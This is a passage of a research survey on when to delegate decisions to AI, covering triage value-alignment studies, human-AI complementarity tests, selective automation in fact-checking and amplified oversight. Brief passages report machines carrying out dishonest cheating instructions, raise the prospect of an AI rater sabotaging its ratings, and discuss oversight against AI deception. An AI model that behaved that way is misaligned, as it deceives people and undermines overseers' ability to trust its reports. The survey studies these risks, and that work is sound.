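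A reliability figure mainly addresses the AI's ability, which is one of the 14 components. Ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would give to an expert. Belief that the AI would protect one's interests and values correlated almost as strongly, at 0.48 and 0.52. Evidence for that belief is harder to include in an assessment, especially when people disagree about the right answer.

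Motivation and risk had no significant correlations across the survey, but they may matter for particular tasks. Respondents thought an AI was about as capable of reading bedtime stories to their child as of scheduling a business meeting. They rated reading the stories as less risky, but were much less willing to delegate it, apparently because they wanted to do it themselves.

The survey predates today's AI assistants, and each version had only about five respondents per task. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) notes that people have become more willing to delegate as AI has improved, and that their survey answers may not match their behavior.

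### A worked assessment

Suppose a housing charity is considering an AI that decides which repair requests need a same-day visit. The charity tests it on 1,000 past requests. Staff had decided these without AI, and repair workers had then recorded which ones were really urgent.

| Type of request | Requests | AI right | Staff right | Urgent requests AI missed | Urgent requests staff missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
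| Plumbing | 500 | 485 | 465 | 5 | 12 |
| Heating | 300 | 285 | 276 | 9 | 6 |
| Damp and structural | 200 | 150 | 176 | 20 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 917 | 34 | 26 |

Overall accuracy is almost the same, at 92.0% and 91.7%, so it would not help the charity decide. Suppose a missed urgent request costs $2,000, a needless same-day visit $100 and a staff decision $5. Letting the AI decide everything would cost $72,600, leaving everything to staff $62,700, and delegating only the plumbing requests $44,900. The AI is more accurate than staff on heating, but its mistakes there cost more because it misses more urgent requests.

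The charity could put the following on one page, though nobody has tested this combination. It is short because too much information can overload people, which is why Spitzer and colleagues showed participants only four of the ten available facts.

| Item | What the manager sees | Why it is included |
|---|---|---|
| Record by type | The table above, with results for both AI and staff | Spitzer and colleagues found a significant gain only when people had information about both the AI and the task |
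| Cost of mistakes | The cost of a missed urgent request and of a needless visit | Lubars and Tan treat the impact of errors as separate from the AI's ability |
| Confidence | Plumbing requests with at least 95% confidence: AI right on 396 of 400, staff on 377. Other plumbing requests: AI right on 89 of 100, staff on 88 | Zhang and colleagues found that people use confidence sensibly when delegating blind, but gain nothing if they do worse on the doubtful cases |
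| Practice | Twenty past requests, including some AI errors, to decide before seeing the AI's answers and the outcomes | Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing people to think reduced agreement with wrong answers, and Berger and colleagues linked feedback to better use of explanations |
| Evidence | For each practice request, the tenant's words that support the AI's answer, beside the full message | Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can make wrong answers persuasive, while players in the tournament by Gor and colleagues benefited from evidence they could check |
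| Deferral | A sample notice: "Passed to staff because the tenant did not say where the leak is" | *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* suggests that deferral can help even without a notice, but the reason lets staff avoid counting the same evidence twice |
| Open questions | Who answers for a missed emergency, whether staff want to keep this work, and whether the supplier profits from fewer visits | Lubars and Tan include accountability, motivation and alignment with people's values |

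On this evidence, the manager could reasonably delegate all the plumbing requests, even those the AI is less confident about, and leave damp and structural problems to staff. Heating requests should stay with staff until the charity has tested more cases, because the difference between nine missed emergencies and six could easily be chance.

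## How do people choose an AI delegate when there is no agreed right answer?

The housing charity in the previous section could find out which repairs had been urgent, but for some decisions no later evidence shows which choice was right. Suppose a car hits a thief and a person who was trying to stop him. The thief's injuries are more serious, and a medic has to choose whom to treat first. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, gave this dilemma to a language model, which chose the thief because of his injuries. When they told the same model to consider what patients morally deserve, it chose the other person. Medics who agree about the injuries could still disagree about whom to treat first, so a record of the AI's accuracy would not help them decide whether to delegate the choice.

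Even ordinary medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, depends partly on values. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) notes that two clinicians can agree on the chance of an emergency and still act differently. Suppose both estimate a 20% chance for a patient. One thinks missing an emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, so she refers anyone whose risk is above 9% (1 in 11). The other thinks it is only twice as bad, so he refers anyone above 33% (1 in 3). They can check the 20% estimate against past cases, but that won't settle whose priorities are better.

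An AI system's decisions also imply such a ratio, even if nobody has chosen one. Yamin and colleagues estimated it by asking models for the probability of an emergency and, separately, for a recommendation. Four models were very good at ranking patients by risk, but their default ratios differed and changed with how much they reasoned. When the researchers specified a ratio, GPT-5.4 followed it closely, while Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not as far as they asked. An organisation that chooses between these models on accuracy alone also adopts priorities it hasn't examined.

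### How In the Moment works

In the Moment is a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It tests whether people are more willing to delegate difficult decisions to an AI that shares their priorities. *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (DARPA, 2023) describes difficult decisions as those where trusted people disagree and no correct answer exists, often under time pressure. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as willingness to delegate such decisions.

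Researchers begin by measuring a person's priorities, which they call decision-making attributes. The person reads about casualties and chooses what to do. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, describes the main American study, which used four attributes. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Attribute | What it measures | What a high scorer might do |
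|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far the person prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treat the victim before the attacker |
| Affiliation focus | How far the person prioritises patients by their closeness to the person's own military unit | Treat a comrade before a stranger with similar injuries |
| Personal safety | How far the person puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous | Wait for the shooting to stop |
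| Search or stay | How far the person prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones | Leave a patient to search a building |

A few answers give only a rough measure of how a person makes decisions. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, estimated that they needed 30 to 50 questions per person in each scenario. They asked fewer and used a statistical method to turn the answers into a smooth distribution. A distribution can distinguish a medic who always takes a middle course from one who alternates between extremes, even if both have the same average.

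Next, developers tune an AI to a target profile. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) did this with instructions that defined an attribute and described how someone high or low in it would behave. They sampled five answers under each instruction, then counted each answer given under the opposite instruction as a vote against that choice. On 62 triage dilemmas, this raised the share of one model's choices that matched the target from about 50% to about 85%.

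A later method from the software company Kitware, presented in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), splits the work between a language model and a simple formula. The model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and the formula picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target. Suppose the target is 0.9 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus. If the model rates treating an innocent stranger at 0.8 for merit and 0.1 for affiliation, and treating a guilty comrade at 0.1 and 0.9, the formula picks the stranger.

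The researchers then calculate an alignment score, which measures how closely the AI's decisions match the person's profile. Cohn and colleagues based theirs on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions, P and Q:

divergence = H(average of P and Q) − average of H(P) and H(Q)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In a simplified case, a medic favours her own unit in 80% of dilemmas. An AI that does so in 70% has a divergence from her of 0.01, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of 0.28, so the first AI is better aligned with her.

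This compares general tendencies, so a high score does not guarantee the same decisions. If the medic and an AI each favour her unit in eight of ten dilemmas, their divergence is 0, but they could still disagree on four of the ten.

Finally, the person reads records of decisions by several unnamed decision-makers. In the studies by Cohn and colleagues, participants did not know whether the decision-makers were people or AI systems, and they saw no alignment scores or explanations. They rated how much they trusted each decision-maker and how willing they would be to delegate to it. McVay and colleagues also made participants choose between an aligned AI and a baseline AI that had no target profile.

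### What the medics preferred

The early results were weak. Cohn and colleagues first tested 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses, and found no significant link between alignment and trust. They then shortened the scenarios and added estimates of how severe the injuries were. This time alignment predicted trust for one attribute, the priority people give to saving the most lives. It also predicted trust for a second attribute, the priority people give to patients likely to recover well, but only after the researchers rescored the same data with a new method, so that result needs a fresh test.

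McVay and colleagues analysed data from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. In 256 forced choices, each one-unit rise in the alignment measure multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned AI by 2.75, which would turn an even chance into 73%. Participants chose the aligned AI over the baseline 85% of the time.

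The 85% sounds much more impressive than the correlations, which imply that alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Both can be true because a medic who is forced to choose will pick the AI she trusts slightly more every time, however little she trusts either. The ratings are therefore better evidence than the choices of how much alignment mattered to the medics.

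*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, a journal paper from October 2025, also reports that sharing decision-making attributes with an AI predicts whether people trust it and delegate to it. That month, British forces tried the method in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, measured medics' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, according to its March 2026 account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. The medics reviewed decisions by a "lead medic" and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. The account gives no results.

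The programme is also moving into cyber defence, where someone may have to decide whether to shut down a vital service to protect confidential data. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a second phase that began in April 2025 and aims for delegation with the human off the loop. The target is for people to prefer the aligned AI to the baseline 85% of the time, up from 60%. The military medics reached that figure, but for triage decisions, not cyber defence.

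### Is a similar delegate a good delegate?

People may prefer a delegate that decides as they do, even when they decide badly. In a pilot for the same programme, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage dilemmas to 263 civilians with no medical training. When a simulated decision-maker made the same choice as a participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great, though agreeing with an untrained civilian is little evidence of skill at triage. Similarly, quiz players in the study by Gor and colleagues were less likely to correct a wrong answer when an AI repeated it.

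The programme wants AI delegates to be aligned with trusted experts as well as competent. That is reasonable if someone tests competence first. Triage includes many questions with right answers, such as whether a patient is bleeding internally, and an AI could share a medic's priorities but still get these wrong. Shared values aren't always essential either. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that delegating a single kind of decision can make sense despite significant differences in values if the AI is accurate enough.

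It is also unclear why the AI should follow the medic's values. The patients have more at stake, and the army may want all its medics to follow the same priorities. If each medic delegates to an AI that matches her profile, two soldiers with the same injuries could get different treatment depending on whose AI makes the decision. Human medics already differ in this way. An army could use software to reduce those differences, but matching each AI to its medic would preserve them.

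Forcing people to choose a delegate also hides how many would rather not delegate. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, let people refuse. They showed 121 participants three AI advisors' answers to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. One advisor recommended the choice that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same choice for different reasons, and a third used the participant's values to argue for the opposite choice. The participants then considered new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates.

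| What the advisor would do | Participants' choices that rejected all three advisors |
|---|---|
| Give advice | 12% |
| Draft a message for the participant to review | 27% |
| Act on the participant's behalf | 38% |

The drafting tasks differed from the others, but the advice and action figures come from the same six tasks. When participants let an advisor act, they chose each of the three about equally often. This is some evidence against the programme's main idea, since an advisor gained no advantage from sharing both a person's values and the favoured choice. But Park and colleagues inferred the favoured choice from a questionnaire about values, and participants may not always have agreed with that choice. Participants also had to choose an advisor without seeing how the advisors would handle the new tasks.

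People may not be able to refuse both AI systems in some of the situations the programme is intended for. McVay and colleagues suggest using an aligned AI as an emergency backup or to extend what a small medical team can do. If no medic is free, the choice is between one AI and another. For any other use, an assessment should include "neither" as an answer.

Text scenarios may also be a poor guide to behaviour in the field. The programme has partly addressed this with virtual reality. McVay and colleagues found that the measured attributes predicted the order in which people treated casualties in the simulation and whom they evacuated. This supports the way the programme measures people's priorities, but it does not show that people would delegate to an aligned AI under fire. Smith and colleagues call for trials in military exercises and emergency drills, and for studies of how trust changes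 after an aligned AI makes a mistake. People in the field would also know they were delegating to a machine, which participants in several of these studies did not.

Some priorities may not be worth copying. Hu and colleagues, working on the same programme, defined fairness as not valuing anyone more because of their group, and cited favouring one's own group as an example of unfairness. In the later studies, much the same tendency is called affiliation focus and is one of the attributes an AI can match. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated. A medic who puts her comrades first may therefore be breaking the rules, and an AI that matches her would do so more consistently.

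DARPA gave a separate team responsibility for ethical, legal and social questions, and Turek said in 2023 that he expected people to be able to override some of the resulting systems. But an override is little help if the aim is for the systems to decide without people. It would be safer to decide in advance which attributes may vary between systems. An army could let each medic's AI differ on whether to search or stay, where either choice is defensible, but prohibit all of them from favoring the army's own side.

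### Delegating to avoid responsibility

People may also delegate a moral decision to avoid making it themselves. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. By default, $5 would go to a charity to give one child a mosquito net. Participants could instead have $7 go to another charity to give seven children vitamin A. They could also delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant, but would then never learn the outcome. For participants who were told that their decision had real consequences, the researchers paid out one donation in ten.

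| | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, mostly students | 17% | 6.75% |
| Second experiment, German and American samples | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Second experiment, hypothetical donations only | 25.9% | 20.7% |
| Second experiment, real donations only | 29.7% | 15.9% |

Participants knew nothing about how the AI would decide, so they had no evidence that it shared their values. Delegating saved them the same effort whether the decision went to the AI or to a person, so laziness does not explain why they treated the two differently. When the decision had real consequences, participants were more willing to delegate to an AI but less willing to delegate to a person. Those who delegated felt less responsible, especially when they delegated to an AI.

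Hüholt and Szech think that people persuade themselves that the AI is capable so that they can avoid the decision without guilt. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated AI's moral ability at an average of 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a person gave an average rating of 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned these conditions at random, so prior opinions are unlikely to explain the pattern. But the change is small, and some people may believe that an AI chooses better than a stranger. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said they did so to get a better decision, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a person.

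Most participants made the choice themselves, and a $7 donation is very different from battlefield triage. But the experiments show that willingness to delegate, which the In the Moment programme treats as trust, can have little to do with what people know about the delegate. The programme is designed for difficult decisions, and participants who found the donation decision very difficult were more than twice as likely to delegate it as those who found it very easy (41% against 17%).

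Delegation can also make it easier to do something that a person would be ashamed to do directly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), using tasks that rewarded cheating. In one, participants reported die rolls and could earn more by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves and others delegated the reporting to a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes three ways of instructing the machine. Participants could state what to report for each roll, choose training data from an honest or dishonest player, or set a goal on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

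According to Scientific American, only about 5% of people were dishonest when they reported die rolls themselves, but 88% were when they set a goal for a machine. Setting a goal let them profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. The machines also made cheating easier because they were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Köbis and colleagues found that explicitly prohibiting dishonesty in the task made the machines less likely to comply, but usually did not stop them completely.

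The die-roll task has a right answer, which participants knew, but the effect of vague instructions could also matter for moral decisions without an agreed answer. A commander who would never sign an order to treat enemy wounded last might accept an AI whose high affiliation focus implies the same decision. Before delegating, an organisation could list the decisions a profile implies, case by case, and ask the person responsible to approve them by name.

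## Which division of work does best in controlled tests?

When a decision has a right answer, researchers can give the same cases to people, to an AI system and to both together, and count the mistakes. An employer deciding whether an AI should advise staff or decide alone needs all three results, because an AI that helps people make fewer mistakes may still make even fewer by itself.

### People and AI together against the better of the two

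Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three results. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, which gave 370 comparisons. To combine measures as different as accuracy and writing quality, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, using a statistic called Hedges' g. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means scoring 2.3 points lower.

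People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (plausible range 0.07 to 0.39), so on average these experiments showed no complementarity. Results varied widely with the task and with whether the people or the AI were better at it.

| Experiments | Joint performance compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
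| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

Two experiments with the same design illustrate the last two rows. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If they had followed the AI on randomly chosen photographs, they would have scored between 73% and 81%, so they must have been good at choosing when to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, though they did not test this.

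In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the negative average mostly reflects decisions people made with AI advice. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average was +0.22, but with a plausible range of −0.42 to 0.87. Researchers have paid much attention to showing the AI's confidence and explaining its answers, but neither made a significant difference.

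Most of those experiments predate modern language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. By October 2026 it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and the pattern was much the same. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but did worse, by 0.35, than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

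Experiments that divided the task between people and AI had better results on both measures. That fits the idea that each should do the part it is better at, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are probably missing.

### Learning and conversation

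One objection to these averages is that the experiments rarely let people learn. Berger and colleagues, whose reanalysis linked explanations combined with feedback to better results, also compared all the studies in the 2024 analysis by feedback alone. People and AI together did 0.12 better than the better of the two alone when participants were told the right answers, and 0.17 worse when they weren't. The evidence is tentative because neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the plausible range for the difference between them is −0.01 to 0.69.

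Most studies also report an average over the whole session, which hides any improvement as participants gain experience. Berger and colleagues obtained case-by-case results for three studies and found that participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from. An organisation that tests an arrangement on beginners may therefore underestimate how well it would work with experienced users.

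Another objection is that people in most of these experiments could only accept or reject a finished answer. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone was right 71% of the time, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which got only 39% right alone, raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

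Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to the experiments by Bansal and colleagues on reviews and law school questions, in which the AI gave fixed advice. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The gains came almost entirely from following the AI when it was right, and were 21–38% of what people would have gained by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

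The contrast might arise because a person in a conversation can question a step or supply a missing fact. But the two sets of experiments also used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not be the cause. Both models are also now old, and a current model would probably answer many more of the questions correctly by itself, leaving people less to add.

The same data suggest that skill at working with AI is partly separate from skill at the task. People who were better at inferring what information the AI had performed better when they worked with it, but not when they worked alone. People who performed best alone were likely, but far from certain, to stay near the top when working with AI.

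### The fact-checking experiment

Few of these studies test selective automation. Agarwal and colleagues tested it in the fact-checking experiment that also measured how lay people weigh an AI's evidence. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and 65% of the statements were. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers recalibrated the probabilities it gave to the words "true" and "false".

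A designer has to decide which statements the AI should handle and what to tell people about the others. There are far too many combinations to test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured a single curve, V(x), which is the share of statements people classify correctly when they see an AI probability of x that the statement is true. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability.

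If the AI decides, it calls a statement true when x, its probability that the statement is true, is above 50%, and false when x is below 50%. Because its probabilities are calibrated, it is right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false". Its accuracy is therefore max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two.

| AI's probability that the statement is true (x) | AI's accuracy, max(x, 1 − x) | People's accuracy when shown x, V(x) | Who should decide |
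|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The AI should decide wherever V(x), a person's accuracy after seeing the AI's probability x, is below max(x, 1 − x). On the measured curve, this happens when x is below 33% or above 69%. In between, people know or can find out enough to improve on the AI. This basic rule for delegation doesn't account for the person's time.

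A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI here, because they could always copy it. The only reasons to automate in this experiment are therefore that people make mistakes when they use the AI's probability and that automation saves them time.

The curve also determines how much to tell people. Precise figures are better than vague ones whenever the curve is lowest near the middle and rises towards both ends, as it does here. Suppose half of the statements have a probability of 24% and half 81%. People who see the exact figures get 76% right on average. If they saw only the average of the two, 52.5%, they would get little more than 62% right. The curve could have a different shape if precise figures made people try much less hard, but the drop in effort here was too small to matter.

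### Results of the second stage

In September 2024, the researchers tested five policies on 2,000 new participants. Each person judged 40 statements, eight under each policy. The table also shows the AI alone for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
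| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only that 57% of the statements sent to them are true | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI | – | 73.3% | 0 |
| People | One of three signals: 24%, 57% or 81% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

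Selective automation was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone and 2.6 points more accurate than people who decided every case with the AI's probability shown to them. It also took less than half as much of people's time as deciding every case. People who saw the AI's probability and decided every case were slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

Once the AI had handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest made no measurable difference. People learn very little from a probability near 50%. An organisation in this position could divide the cases between the AI and people, and let people work on theirs unaided. If people must make every decision, perhaps for legal reasons, the AI's help adds 3.5 points, and a three-level signal works as well as an exact figure.

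For every 1,000 statements, selective automation gives about 15 more right answers than the AI alone, but it takes people between four and six hours, or roughly 20 minutes for each extra right answer. That may be worthwhile for an encyclopedia but not for a social media company checking millions of posts.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model that used both the AI's probability and the one each person reported. It was right 75.3% of the time, only slightly more often than simply dividing the cases, so a more complex way of combining what these people and this AI knew would have added little.

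### Could the designer correct people's mistakes?

People who saw the AI's probability would have been 2.2 points more accurate if they had reasoned perfectly. Correcting the overconfidence described earlier would have accounted for 1.7 of those points.

A designer might offset this overconfidence by exaggerating the AI's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to do this, which included reporting 100% whenever the true figure was 75% or more. A designer who assumed that people would never notice would expect 74.7% accuracy. Once people learned what the inflated figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% that people achieved with the true figures in the first stage, because the inflated figures carry less information.

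### The assumption behind the curve

Using one curve to predict untested policies requires assuming that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Suppose one group sees "70%" for statements that the AI rates at exactly 70%, and another sees "70%" for a mixture of statements, half of which the AI rates at 50% and half at 90%. Under this assumption, both groups are equally accurate.

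The second stage tested the first-stage predictions, and all of them came within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for unaided people, who scored 68.9% rather than the predicted 67.3%. This is probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people, which made the mixture that unaided people faced easier than a set of statements that the AI rates at exactly 65%.

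That violation is too small to change which policy is best. But people and the AI were relying on largely separate evidence. The correlation between their probabilities was 0.2 or less among true statements, and also among false ones. When both rely on the same evidence, as in the radiology experiment, the curve could be badly misleading, and an organisation would have to test its chosen policy directly. The usual methods of learning to defer have a different weakness. They assume that people's accuracy stays the same whatever they see and whichever cases they receive. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to learn from past records how people's answers change with what the system shows them.

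### What a better AI changes

V(x) describes people, so the researchers could combine it with a newer model's probabilities without recruiting anyone. They did this for GPT-5.6 Sol on 5,000 of the statements. All the figures for joint work in this table are predictions.

| AI | AI alone | People decide everything with its help | Best mix | Share sent to people in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
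| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With the newest system, requiring a person to make every decision would lower accuracy by 3.4 points. The best mix still sends people 139 of every 1,000 statements, but it gets only three or four more right than the AI alone, a gain of less than half a point. On most of those 139 statements, people are only slightly better than the AI.

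The prediction assumes that people would respond to a probability from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. The curve would change if they trusted a stronger system more, as they might, or if they used AI search tools of their own, as they could today.

Errors in the answer key are a bigger problem. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong and found that 12 had wrong or ambiguous labels. If that share held for all its apparent errors, its true error rate would be about 5%, not 14%. Twenty statements are too few for a precise estimate, but labelling errors on anything like this scale would be much larger than a gain of less than half a point. The data therefore cannot show whether people would still improve on this AI.

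A system can send a smaller share of cases to people without neglecting them. In a maze game in *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three capable models gave a human partner the first move about 80% of the time when the partner's route was shorter and almost never otherwise. A weaker model involved the partner largely regardless of who was closer. The only human players were four of the researchers.

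### Checking the output of other AI systems

AI developers rely on similar fact-checking, because they train and test models partly on judgements of whether their outputs are accurate and safe. As the outputs become harder to judge, people need help from AI. Researchers at Google DeepMind call this amplified oversight. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web for evidence and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those ratings that agreed.

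| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI when more than 62% confident, people otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same split, with people shown the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Only 280 sentences went to people. Their majority vote was right on 71% of these, compared with 61% for the AI, so people improved accuracy on them even though they were much less accurate than the AI overall.

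When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences it had rated correctly and worse on those it had not. When they saw only its search results and quotations, individual accuracy on the sentences it had rated correctly rose from 71% to 79%, and they did no worse on the others. In the Wikipedia experiment, the AI's help added nothing once it had handled the easy cases, perhaps because people there received only a number close to 50%, while people here received material they could check.

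These gains may be somewhat overstated. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. The raters behind the 91.3% result had also had more chance to practise than the unaided raters behind the 89.3% result. In a later round, the split reached 90.3% accuracy with practised raters who had no help. Showing these raters evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. The best form of help can therefore change within a few rounds of the same work.

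On a wider range of tasks, the benefit almost disappeared. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions that tested expert knowledge, factual accuracy, reading long texts and detecting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and the people were more than 420 members of the public. After setting aside one group of questions that was too easy for the AI, the researchers tested ways of combining the AI's and people's answers on 952 questions. The AI was right on 68.9% and people's majority vote on 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

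Perfectly sorting the questions between the AI and people would have added only about nine percentage points, because the AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of them. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance.

People could have helped most on two of the deception tasks. They noticed manipulation and patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI detected technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. Sending people the cases where the AI is unsure would make poor use of this difference, because the AI was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

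Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions the AI was least confident about. Showing them the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's own. Most of the gain came on questions the AI had answered correctly, and the improvement on those it had answered incorrectly was not significant.

In another test, the AI split each question into parts and gave people the parts it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not help detect deception, where the AI could leave out the part that mattered. Given a conversation about gardening, for instance, it wrote questions about gardening but none about whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

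Confident errors are a problem even when selective automation succeeds. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that their AI rater made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences above the confidence threshold. Without random checks, no person would see those sentences, so improving the reviewers or their tools would not catch these errors.

### What accuracy tests leave out

Most of these experiments count every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that involving people may be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, provided it prevents rare and very serious mistakes.

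The tests also last hours or days, while a handover may last years. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues does not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention, so it cannot test Bainbridge's warning about people who are left with only the hard cases.

The Wikipedia statements also did not come from anyone trying to deceive the AI, but oversight has to work against deliberate deception, including by AI systems. Jain and colleagues argue that people and AI raters with different weaknesses may be harder to fool together, and that an AI rater might itself learn to sabotage its ratings. They also argue that people will have to be consulted about what they want as their values change. These are reasons to keep people involved even where they no longer improve average accuracy, but the experiments do not measure how much that protection is worth.

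Measuring how well adding people protects against rare disasters would take far larger tests. Suppose an AI makes a catastrophic error in 2 of every 10,000 cases, and adding people would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need more than 200,000 cases under each arrangement, over 100 times the number of sentences Jain and colleagues used.

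## What happened when hospitals, courts and welfare agencies brought algorithms into decisions?

Breast screening is one of the few fields where researchers have compared ways of using AI on hundreds of thousands of real cases. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every scan, although more than 99% of the women screened do not have cancer. Radiologists are scarce, so health services want to know whether software can safely take over some of the reading. Courts and child welfare agencies have introduced simpler risk scores, mainly as advice, with much less encouraging results.

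### The Swedish screening trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe who made which decisions in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

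| Decision | Standard screening | AI-supported screening |
|---|---|---|
| How many radiologists read the scan | Always two | One if the score is 1–9, two if it is 10 |
| Which areas look suspicious | Radiologists | Radiologists, who then see the software's marks on scans scored 8–10 |
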